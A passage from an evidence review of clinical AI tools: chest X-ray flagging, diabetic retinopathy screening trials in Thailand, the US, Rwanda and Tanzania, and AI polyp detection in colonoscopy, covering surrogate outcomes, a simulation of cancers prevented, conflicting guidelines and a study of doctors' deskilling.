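In *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji argues that diagnostic AI could have the same effect, because it can identify more people who need a scan or a biopsy without adding scanners or specialists. No study has yet measured such a delay for AI, and LungIMPACT could not have detected one. Patients from both kinds of day used the same CT scanners, so if the software's marks led to more scans, both groups would have waited longer and the difference between their waits would have stayed the same. Detecting the delay would require comparing hospitals with and without the software, and also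 recording waits for patients who came to the scanner by other routes.

A hospital can keep its urgent queue manageable by limiting how many X-rays the software flags. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026), part of the RADICAL study, tested this with the same version of qXR, using a panel of radiologists as the reference standard. When the software flagged X-rays based on a combination of findings chosen by local radiologists and the company, it caught fewer than half of those the panel considered urgently suspicious. A better combination caught 83% of them in one test set, but it flagged 24% of all X-rays, more than the local radiologists could handle. With a threshold meant to hold flags to about 15% of all X-rays, the software flagged 12.5% and caught 60% of the urgently suspicious ones. Radiologists would still read the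 suspicious X-rays that it no longer flagged, but those would wait in the ordinary queue.

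## Eye screening for diabetes: usable images, referrals and attendance

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Diabetic retinopathy* (Bone, 2026) describes it as a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. The disease rarely causes symptoms until it is advanced, so health services try to find it early by photographing the retinas of people with diabetes. Laser treatment or injections into the eye can then save much of a patient's sight.

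Screening prevents blindness only if treatment follows, and many patients never receive it. Tanzania's Kilimanjaro region has had photographic screening since 2010, but only 42% of people referred to the eye clinic went, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (ISRCTN, 2023), the registry entry for a trial there.

Software can read the photographs within minutes, while the patient is still at the diabetes clinic. In the United States it can replace a separate appointment with an eye specialist. In Thailand, Rwanda and Tanzania, where screening staff already took photographs, it mainly spares patients a wait of days or weeks for someone elsewhere to read the images.

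### From stored photographs to Thai clinics

Reading retinal photographs was one of the first medical tasks on which AI matched specialists. In 2016, researchers at Google reported in JAMA that their software had a sensitivity of 97.5% on one set of stored photographs and 96.1% on another, with a specificity above 93% on both. A panel of ophthalmologists supplied the reference standard. The larger set had 9,963 photographs, but the main results excluded the roughly one in ten that were not fully gradable. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) also used only gradable photographs, 25,326 of them from Thailand's national screening programme.

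About 4.5 million people in Thailand have diabetes, and the country has roughly 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's software. Most of the nurses felt able to spot diabetic eye disease but did not know how to grade its severity, so a quick and reliable answer should have helped them.

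In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Google had designed it to do this because blur can hide signs of disease. Photographs taken in a bright room often come out badly because patients' pupils don't widen, but only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see an ophthalmologist on another day, often at a distant hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Nurses spent time retaking photographs to avoid this. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and at one clinic staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

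The software may have correctly read every photograph it accepted, so these problems are compatible with all the accuracy figures from 2016. Google later changed the rule. Its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that specialists began to review the ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it brought back some of the specialist reading that the software was meant to replace.

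In a larger study in the Thai programme, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, comparable to retinal specialists, according to the review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. But the study's own report, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, lists 2,412 referrals among 7,651 patients (31.5%), including people with milder disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

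### Counting the people without a usable image

When a study leaves out ungradable photographs, its sensitivity describes only the people whose photographs worked. For everyone who came to be screened, it is

sensitivity with gradable photographs × share of people with the disease whose photographs are gradable

*Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* recruited 236 people at Australian hospital diabetes clinics and Aboriginal Medical Services to test retinopathy software. The researchers excluded 33 (14%) because their photographs were ungradable or missing, mostly due to small pupils or cataracts. Among the other 203, sensitivity was 96.9% and specificity 87.7%. To show how much the exclusions matter, the table recalculates both figures on the assumption that the disease was as common among the 33 as among the 203.

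| What happens to the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 96.9% | 87.7% |
| The clinic sends them home without a referral | 83% | 89% |
| The clinic refers them all | 97% | 75% |

If the clinic sends them home, it misses 17% of people with the disease instead of 3%. The true loss could well be greater, because people with cataracts tend to be older and may have had diabetes for longer. If the disease were twice as common among the 33, sensitivity would fall to about 73%. Referring them all, as the Thai clinics had chosen to do, is safer, but it raises the share of healthy people who get a referral from 12% to 25%.

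The share of ungradable images varies widely. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists 29.4% and 35.0% for two American studies and 58.3% for a Thai study of Google's software. In the Thai study, staff started to widen patients' pupils with eye drops only partway through. The drops can help, but they blur a patient's vision for a few hours.

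Published accuracy figures often omit all of this. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of AI in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had left out ungradable images. Accuracy figures also exclude patients for other reasons. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), 220 people had the AI screening, but 37 never had the ophthalmologist's examination used for comparison, and one of the two analyses dropped another 20 because of poor photographs. That analysis therefore covers 163 people, 74% of those screened.

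Unusable images were an even bigger problem in an Australian study of software for glaucoma, a disease that slowly destroys the optic nerve. Two general practices recruited 414 people, but the software could analyse images from only 277. Jain and colleagues report a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 94.6% in that group, and rate the study at high risk of bias because so many people were missing from the analysis. If glaucoma was as common among the other 137, the software found about 43% of all cases. It missed about a third of cases even when it could analyse the images, so better cameras alone would not make a negative result very reassuring.

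### ACCESS: an eye examination at the diabetes visit

Many people with diabetes do not have their eyes photographed at all. Only 35–72% of young Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). Common reasons for missing them are confusion about whether they are necessary, the time another appointment takes, and difficulty with transport.

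The ACCESS trial randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre in Baltimore. None had known eye disease or an eye examination in the previous six months. In the AI group, staff photographed both eyes during the diabetes visit, without eye drops, and a program called IDx-DR reported within a minute whether disease was present. No doctor had to confirm the result. The control group received a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered, and a handout on how to arrange it.

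All 81 people in the AI group completed the examination, and every photograph was usable. In the control group, 18 of 82 (22%) completed one within six months. The 100% completion rate partly results from the design, because these people had already agreed to take part and were examined at the same visit. In ordinary use, some would refuse or leave early. But the trial was meant to test offering the examination where patients already are, and the difference of 78 percentage points is large enough that many people could refuse and completion would still be higher than in the control group.

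The control figure may be unusually low, since Wolf and colleagues had expected about 60%. A longer follow-up might also have narrowed the gap, because the usual interval between examinations is at least a year and someone last examined seven months earlier had little reason to hurry.

The software flagged 25 of the 81 people in its group, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this follow-through rate with the 22% in the control group. The two rates are not comparable, despite the randomisation, because the 25 had just heard that they had signs of eye disease, while the people in the control group had heard only that they should have a check. Counting everyone in each group, 16 of 81 (20%) in the software group and 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group saw a specialist, which is practically the same.

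The two groups differed in who saw a specialist. None of the 18 people in the control group who saw one had the disease. In the AI group, a retinal specialist reviewed the photographs and estimated the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. The software flagged 25 of the 81 people, which at those rates corresponds to 10 people with the disease and 15 false alarms. If the disease was equally common in the control group, about 10 people there had it too, and six months of ordinary referral found none of them. This could be partly chance, since 18 people chosen at random would include no one with the disease about 9% of the time.

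Each of the 15 false alarms meant a worrying result and an unnecessary appointment. The trial was small, took place at a single centre, and included some participants who already knew the software from an earlier study. US regulators had not cleared the software for people under 22, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the company that makes it.

### Why less accurate software can find more disease

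The figures from ACCESS show how software could help even if specialists are better at detecting retinopathy. If 100 young people had retinopathy and 22% attended an eye exam, specialists who never missed a case would find 22. If software examined all 100 with a sensitivity of 85.7%, the figure from an earlier study by the same group, it would flag about 86. If 64% of those followed through, 55 would reach a specialist.

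By the same arithmetic, the software would need a sensitivity of only about 34% to get as many patients to a specialist as ordinary referral does. Such software would rank far below any eye doctor in a reader comparison, and nobody should use it, because it would wrongly reassure about two-thirds of people with the disease. The calculation assumes that people with the disease are as likely to attend as anyone else, but the required sensitivity is so low that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

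Much of this gain may come from the camera rather than the AI. Without the AI, a nurse could still take the photographs at the diabetes visit and send them to a specialist to read later. Wolf and colleagues considered such a comparison group but chose ordinary referral because it is the standard of care. They also say that nobody has validated remote reading services against what later happens to patients' eyes. These are fair reasons, but the choice means that ACCESS tested the camera and the software together.

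If specialists reading photographs remotely would examine just as many people, the case for AI depends on what an immediate result adds. Wolf and colleagues report that only 5–30% of patients follow through when remote specialists find disease. They also cite a study in which follow-through rose from 35% to 72% when patients got their results on the spot. Two African trials tested the effect of immediate results more directly, because both groups in each trial had their retinas photographed.

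### Immediate results in Rwanda and Tanzania

Mathenge and colleagues published the Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, in 2022. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, the software analysed photographs of 827 people and flagged 275 for referral. The researchers randomised only those 275, which kept the software's accuracy out of the comparison. One group of 136 received the result immediately, with a colour-coded report. The other 139 received it by text message and phone call three to five days later, after human graders had read the photographs.

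Leigh and colleagues report that 51.5% of the first group, who heard their results immediately, attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of the second group (odds ratio 1.62, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61). That is about 70 people compared with 55. The first group also came sooner. The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so better detection cannot explain the difference in attendance.

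The evidence is not strong. The confidence interval starts at 1.00, so the result would have been unconvincing if a few patients had behaved differently. The trial also can't separate the effect of getting the result sooner from the effect of how it was delivered, because one group got it in person and the other by phone. Nearly half of the people who got an immediate result still did not attend. The trial excluded patients with ungradable photographs, who might be harder to persuade because the clinic could not tell them that they had a disease.

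The Tanzanian trial is larger and found a bigger difference. *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Half had an AI reading and counselling on the spot. For the other half, a doctor at the eye hospital graded the photographs, and staff phoned with the result and the same counselling, usually two to four weeks after the screening. Within eight weeks, 35.9% of people with referable disease in the AI group had attended a specialist clinic, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Those who attended came after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other.

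The registry entry defines the main outcome as attendance among everyone who truly had referable disease, as judged by certified British graders. A patient whose disease the software missed and who did not attend therefore counts as a failure of the AI group. This makes the 35.9% especially useful, because it reflects both the software's missed cases and the patients who ignored their referrals.

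The eight-week limit probably favours the AI group, though. The eight weeks ran from screening, so someone who heard by phone after four weeks had only four left to get to the clinic. Some people in the comparison group presumably attended later, and a count at six months would show whether the software increased attendance or mostly led the same patients to attend earlier. Both would be useful, but increased attendance would matter much more to people who would otherwise lose their sight.

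Leigh and colleagues combined six studies, including ACCESS and RAIDERS but not the Tanzanian trial, and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Attendance rose by about 12 to 42 percentage points, with the largest gains where few people had attended before. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. In one of the American studies, staff also phoned patients to book the appointment, which would probably raise attendance even without AI. Leigh and colleagues also point out that a human grader in the clinic could give an immediate result. Few clinics have a grader to spare, so the practical advantage of software may be that it is available every day.

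### Treatment and sight

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have shown that AI eye screening gets more people treated or preserves anyone's sight. Most studies measure only accuracy or attendance. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* assessed how well Google's software still read photographs after it had screened about 600,000 patients. A 2026 study of 3,745 American adults, described in The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*, measured attendance at specialist eye care. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable imaging for various diseases, including two that used retinal photographs, and found that none of the 20 had measured patient outcomes.

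The Tanzanian trial may come closest. One secondary outcome in its registry entry is the number of patients who receive their first treatment for retinopathy, but LSHTM's summary gives no figure for it. The researchers also plan to estimate quality-adjusted life years with a model, which would be linked evidence.

Attendance is a fairly good surrogate for benefit to patients here, because treatment works. LSHTM cites the British national screening programme as a success. But many people with referable disease need only monitoring, so far fewer people will be treated than attend. Eye clinics also need room for the extra patients, just as the English hospitals needed CT appointments after an alert.

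Suppose that, as in Tanzania, 18 more people attend for every 100 with referable disease. If a third of those 18 need treatment soon, and two-thirds of those who need it get it, about four more people are treated per 100 with referable disease. Both fractions are invented. Only some of the four would have gone blind without treatment, and probably not for years.

A trial with eight weeks or even a year of follow-up could not detect such an effect on sight. The researchers in Tanzania could learn more at modest cost by following the same participants for longer. They already used the eye hospital's electronic records to count who attended, and those patients' notes should show who had laser treatment or injections and how well they could see afterwards. People who never came to the hospital would be missing from the records, so the researchers would also have to find them and test their eyesight.

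## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: more polyps found, uncertain effect on cancer

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and checks the lining for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor usually removes any polyps on the spot, so the patient needs no referral or second appointment before treatment. Software that helps find polyps therefore avoids many of the losses seen with chest X-rays and eye screening. More than 40 randomised trials have tested such software, and on the whole doctors find more polyps with it. None of the trials measured whether fewer patients get bowel cancer.

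### What the software marks

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video during the colonoscopy. When part of the picture looks like a polyp, the software draws a box around it on the monitor, and some systems also make a sound. The aim, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), is to find polyps that the doctor might otherwise miss. The doctor still decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it.

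The software can mark only what the camera shows. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a statement by the World Endoscopy Organization, cites an estimate that doctors miss 26% of adenomas, the polyps from which most bowel cancers grow. Some of the missed adenomas lie behind folds of the bowel and never appear on the screen. Doctors also overlook adenomas that do appear there, and one study cited in the statement put these at 14% of adenomas.

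An adenoma is a benign growth of glandular tissue, and most adenomas never become cancer. *Advancing the Evaluation of Risk-Stratified Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a computer model of colorectal cancer in which only some adenomas are "progressive", meaning they can become cancer, but all may grow from small (up to 5 mm) to large (10 mm or more). A doctor can't tell by looking at a 4 mm adenoma whether it is progressive, so doctors usually remove it. Advanced adenomas, which are large or look worrying under the microscope, carry the highest risk. Flat growths called sessile serrated lesions can also become cancer but normally don't count as adenomas.

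### Why doctors count adenomas

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of a bowel cancer that appears after the colonoscopy. These cancers resemble the interval cancers that breast screening trials use as an endpoint. They are rare and take years to appear, whereas a hospital can calculate a detection rate within weeks, which made the rate an attractive surrogate outcome.

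The adenoma detection rate probably works well for comparing doctors because it reflects how carefully they examine the bowel. A doctor who cleans the bowel lining, looks behind the folds and takes enough time will find more small adenomas, and also more of the large, flat or hidden growths that are more likely to cause cancer. Software that draws boxes around small adenomas in plain view can raise the rate without making the rest of the examination more careful. Surrogate outcomes often fail for this reason. A measure that predicts which patients will do well can still mislead about a new tool if the tool improves the measure without changing what made it predictive.

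The detection rate also rises as much for a patient with one 3 mm adenoma as for a patient with several large ones.

### Twenty-two more adenomas, one of them advanced

In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarise a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. They found advanced lesions in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it. The American guideline, Sultan's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, gives the gain in advanced lesions as 2 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 4). The raw difference is 1.2 points, but applying the pooled relative increase of 16% to 11.5% gives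 about 1.8, which rounds to 2.

Counting polyps instead of patients makes the imbalance clearer. Per 100 colonoscopies, doctors found 65 adenomas without the software and 87 with it, while advanced adenomas rose from 12 to 13. So about one in 22 of the extra adenomas was advanced, compared with nearly one in five of those that doctors found unaided. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sets of trials and the change in advanced adenomas could be due to chance.

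Individual trials mostly follow this pattern. *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (Gotkine, 2023) describes a Spanish trial of 3,213 people who had tested positive for traces of blood in their stool. *多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率* (趙, 2026), a news report in Chinese, says that in a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, the adenoma detection rate was 59% with the software and 53% without it, and that the gain was mainly in adenomas under 1 cm.

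Removing more small adenomas does not necessarily prevent more cancers. Many would never have become dangerous, so patients gain nothing from their removal and have been overdiagnosed. Others grow slowly enough that the next colonoscopy would catch them in time. Cancers that appear after a colonoscopy may come from growths that the software does little to help find, such as those outside the camera's view. The software's effect on the detection of serrated lesions is also uncertain. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) analysed each product separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*. Most products seemed to increase detection of these lesions, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

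There is a reasonable case for finding more small adenomas. Every large adenoma was once small, and doctors cannot tell which small ones will progress and remove only those. Han-Mo Chiu, who presented the Taiwanese results, argues that even small adenomas are more likely to have advanced changes in people with a positive stool test. The trials cannot show how many of the extra adenomas would have become cancers, but if even a few would have, finding them could matter a great deal to those patients.

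They may also exaggerate the gain in detection. Doctors could see whether the software was on, and Downes and colleagues warn that people may work differently when they know someone is observing them. Results in ordinary practice have been mixed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month test at Stanford in which the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it. The unit then stopped using the software.

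Detection did rise in the largest test in ordinary practice. Dominitz and colleagues compared 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities that had received the software with 97 that had not yet received it. Facilities received it in random order. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The gain relative to the other facilities was about 5 percentage points, smaller than the 8 in the pooled trials. The researchers found no improvement for serrated lesions. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that they had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas.

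### Eleven fewer cancers, 635 more people under surveillance

The guideline groups used a simulation because no trials had counted cancers. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, modelled groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years after screening. The table gives the results per 10,000 people screened directly by colonoscopy, as Bretthauer and colleagues present them.

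| Over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing surveillance colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding after colonoscopy | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

On these figures, doctors would have to use the software in about 910 colonoscopies to prevent one cancer, and in 5,000 to prevent one death. About 58 more people would need surveillance, meaning repeat colonoscopies after a doctor finds polyps, for each cancer prevented, and about 320 more for each death prevented. Each repeat involves a day or more of emptying the bowel, time off work and a small risk of injury.

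The increase in surveillance is much more certain than the benefit. The trials measured how many more patients have an adenoma found, and many of those findings lead to further appointments under follow-up rules. In a separate analysis of trial data, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that the share of patients for whom US guidelines recommend more intensive surveillance rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with the software.

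The estimate of 11 fewer cancers relies on detection rate as a surrogate. The model takes the higher detection rate from the trials and applies the relationship between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers. It therefore assumes that software finding an adenoma protects a patient as much as a more careful doctor finding one, which is uncertain. If finding the extra adenomas gave half as much protection, the model would predict between five and six fewer cancers but the same 635 people under surveillance, or about 115 for each cancer prevented.

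The balance also depends on who has the colonoscopy. Among people screened first with a stool test, Hassan and colleagues estimate that the software would lead to about five fewer cancers and 82 more people needing surveillance per 10,000. This is about 16 more people under surveillance for each cancer prevented, far fewer than the earlier figure of 58. More than half of this group would need surveillance even without the software, so extra findings change less for them. The benefit is just as uncertain, because the confidence interval again includes an increase in cancers.

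Other models have estimated much larger benefits. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review, describes one from 2023 that estimated 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. It modeled repeated screening over a lifetime from the age of 45, so its estimate should be larger than that of a ten-year model. But the assumptions probably matter as well. Hassan and colleagues found that their own results were sensitive to how much protection they assumed colonoscopy itself gives.

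### Three verdicts on the same evidence

In March 2025, three groups published guidelines that relied on the same review of trials and the same simulation. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and the BMJ's guideline project collaborated on the evidence review. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) used the BMJ panel's evidence. Some people worked on more than one of the guidelines, including Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA's and co-wrote the BMJ's.

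| | BMJ panel | ESGE | AGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Weak recommendation against routine use | Weak recommendation for use | No recommendation |
| Reason for the colonoscopy | Any | Screening or polyp surveillance | Any |
| Who decided | Patients, healthcare providers and methodologists | Endoscopy experts, by 13 votes to 6 | Content experts and methodologists |
| Main consideration | Burdens likely to affect many patients | A chance of avoiding cancer or death | Very low certainty about cancer, with added burden and cost |

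The BMJ guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) takes an individual patient's perspective on whether to use the software. The benefit is small, if it exists at all, while many people are likely to have extra colonoscopies. A patient who cares most about avoiding unnecessary procedures and worry would reasonably decline the software.

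Most of the European panel put more weight on even a small chance of avoiding cancer. They thought most well-informed patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would want the software. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since those patients have already accepted an unpleasant examination to lower a fairly small risk. But some may have agreed to it expecting not to need another for years. The six who voted against thought the benefit too small to justify more overdiagnosis and surveillance.

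The two panels therefore disagree mainly about what patients would choose. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about the software, so both panels relied on their own judgement. Researchers could study these preferences fairly cheaply by showing patients the modelled numbers, including the uncertainty, and asking which examination they would prefer.

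The American panel judged that it could not recommend either choice. Benjamin Lebwohl, one of its authors, was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and more colonoscopies but less certain how far it would reduce colon cancer, according to *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* in Becker's ASC. The panel also considered the cost to health services, which the BMJ panel left for a later update. The American panel expects the software to improve. In a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), Sultan said that "right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions", and that it needs to help with polyps that are hard to find.

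AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate an important surrogate but makes no recommendation. The Veterans Health Administration, however, bought the software for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Jason Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the detection results and a survey of users had led to the purchase. He acknowledged that nobody knows for certain whether there will be fewer cancers, but thought earlier research gave good reason to expect that.

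The conflict over surveillance comes partly from the follow-up rules. The AGA suggests reassessing the intervals between colonoscopies as software finds more polyps. If people with one or two tiny adenomas could wait as long as people with none, much of the extra burden would disappear. That would strengthen the case for the software, even if its effect on cancer remained uncertain.

### Testing the 47% fall in later cancers

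A study presented in May 2026 suggests that AI-assisted colonoscopy may reduce bowel cancer. Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues used US electronic health records to compare people who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019, before AI was common, with people who had one in 2022–2025. They matched the two groups, each of more than 1.5 million people, on age, illnesses and other characteristics. Between 6 and 36 months after the colonoscopy, 0.11% of the later group were diagnosed with bowel cancer, 47% less than the 0.21% in the earlier group, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026).

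HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) says the findings suggest that better detection benefits patients. Butt more cautiously described "a temporal association, and not causation". He pointed out that hospitals had also run programmes to improve colonoscopy, doctors had become more aware of detection targets, and surveillance guidelines had changed.

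The size of the 47% fall is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. The study compared periods, so the later group includes people whose doctors did not use AI. If doctors used AI in 40% of the later colonoscopies (a hypothetical figure), preventing every cancer in those patients would lower the total by at most 40%. In the simulation, using AI in every colonoscopy reduced cancers diagnosed afterwards from 34 to 23 per 10,000 over ten years, or by about a third. On either calculation, something other than AI must explain part of the fall.

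One possible explanation is that the later patients had less time to develop cancer. By May 2026, nobody examined after May 2023 could have completed 36 months of follow-up. If the colonoscopies were spread evenly over 2022–2025 and the records ended with 2025, the average patient in the later group was followed for only about 17 of the 30 months in which a cancer would count. The share with cancer would then be roughly 44% lower even if the risk had not changed. A comparison of simple percentages would not correct for this, though the researchers may have done so.

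The adenoma figures also look wrong. The records show adenomas in 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, whereas doctors in the randomised trials found them in about 40%. Most adenomas were evidently missing from the part of the records that the study counted, so the doubling could come from better record-keeping as easily as from better detection.

A more convincing study would compare people examined in the same years at places with and without the software. The Veterans Health Administration may already have the patients for such a study. All its facilities can now use the software, but researchers could still count later cancers among people examined during the months when only some had it. They would need to follow these patients for years and account for later AI-assisted colonoscopies at both sets of facilities.

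A new randomised trial would need about 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. Detecting a fall from 15 to 13 deaths per 10,000 would take more than half a million in each group. The randomised trial ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention) assigns the software by day, much as LungIMPACT did.

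### NordICC and the limits of colonoscopy itself

AI can only add to whatever protection colonoscopy already gives, and the best trial of colonoscopy found less protection than many had expected. EMJ's *One Colonoscopy Cut Cancer Incidence but Not Mortality After 13 Years* reports that policymakers had largely accepted estimates from observational studies and models of at least a 50% reduction in both cancers and deaths.

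The NordICC trial randomised 84,583 people aged 55 to 64 in Norway, Poland and Sweden to either an invitation for one colonoscopy or no screening. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports the results after 13 years. Bowel cancer developed in 1.46% of the invited group and 1.80% of the uninvited group, a relative reduction of 19%. In the same groups, 0.41% and 0.47% respectively died from bowel cancer, a difference that could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.08).

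Only 42% of those invited had the colonoscopy, which dilutes the effect. GI & Hepatology News' *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* reports the researchers' estimates that, if everyone had attended, cancers would have fallen from 180 to 100 per 10,000 people and deaths from 47 to 33. The 11 cancers and 2 deaths prevented by AI in the simulation would add about a seventh to colonoscopy's effect on cancers and on deaths. This comparison is rough because the periods and populations differ, and the estimate for deaths is very uncertain.

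NordICC also suggests a limit on how many cancers detection software could prevent. Of the 11,841 people who had the colonoscopy, 65 were later diagnosed with bowel cancer, or about 55 per 10,000 over 13 years. Even perfect software could not have prevented more than those 65 cases, and it could not have prevented any that grew from a polyp that was hidden from the camera or formed after the examination.

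The trial leaves open the possibility that colonoscopy prevents deaths. Its confidence interval includes a reduction of nearly a third, and follow-up continues. But only 0.47% of the unscreened group died of bowel cancer, compared with the 0.82% the researchers had expected when they planned the trial, although the number of cancers was about as predicted. The researchers suggest that better treatment may explain the lower death rate. When doctors can cure more of the cancers found through symptoms, preventing a cancer or finding it early saves fewer lives, however accurate the test.

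The detection rate is a surrogate for cancer, which is itself an imperfect surrogate for death. But avoiding cancer, unlike avoiding a small adenoma, matters to patients directly because it spares them surgery, chemotherapy and fear. Kaminski and colleagues argue that screening might be justified for this reason alone, and the same argument would apply to polyp software if it prevented cancers.

### Whether doctors get worse without the software

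Routine use of AI might also change how doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in about three months afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

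That is possible, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier, and the later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. Osmani suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

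The colonoscopies done with AI in the later period add to the doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had the software. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Detection would likely fall both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. It could also fall in both cases if AI had made doctors less attentive in all their examinations, so the figures do not rule out this effect.

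Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups were already used to working with it. This cannot explain the result at the Veterans facilities, because the comparison sites had not yet received the software.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Once the researchers adjusted for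 differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after losing the software was not clearly higher than their rate before they had it.

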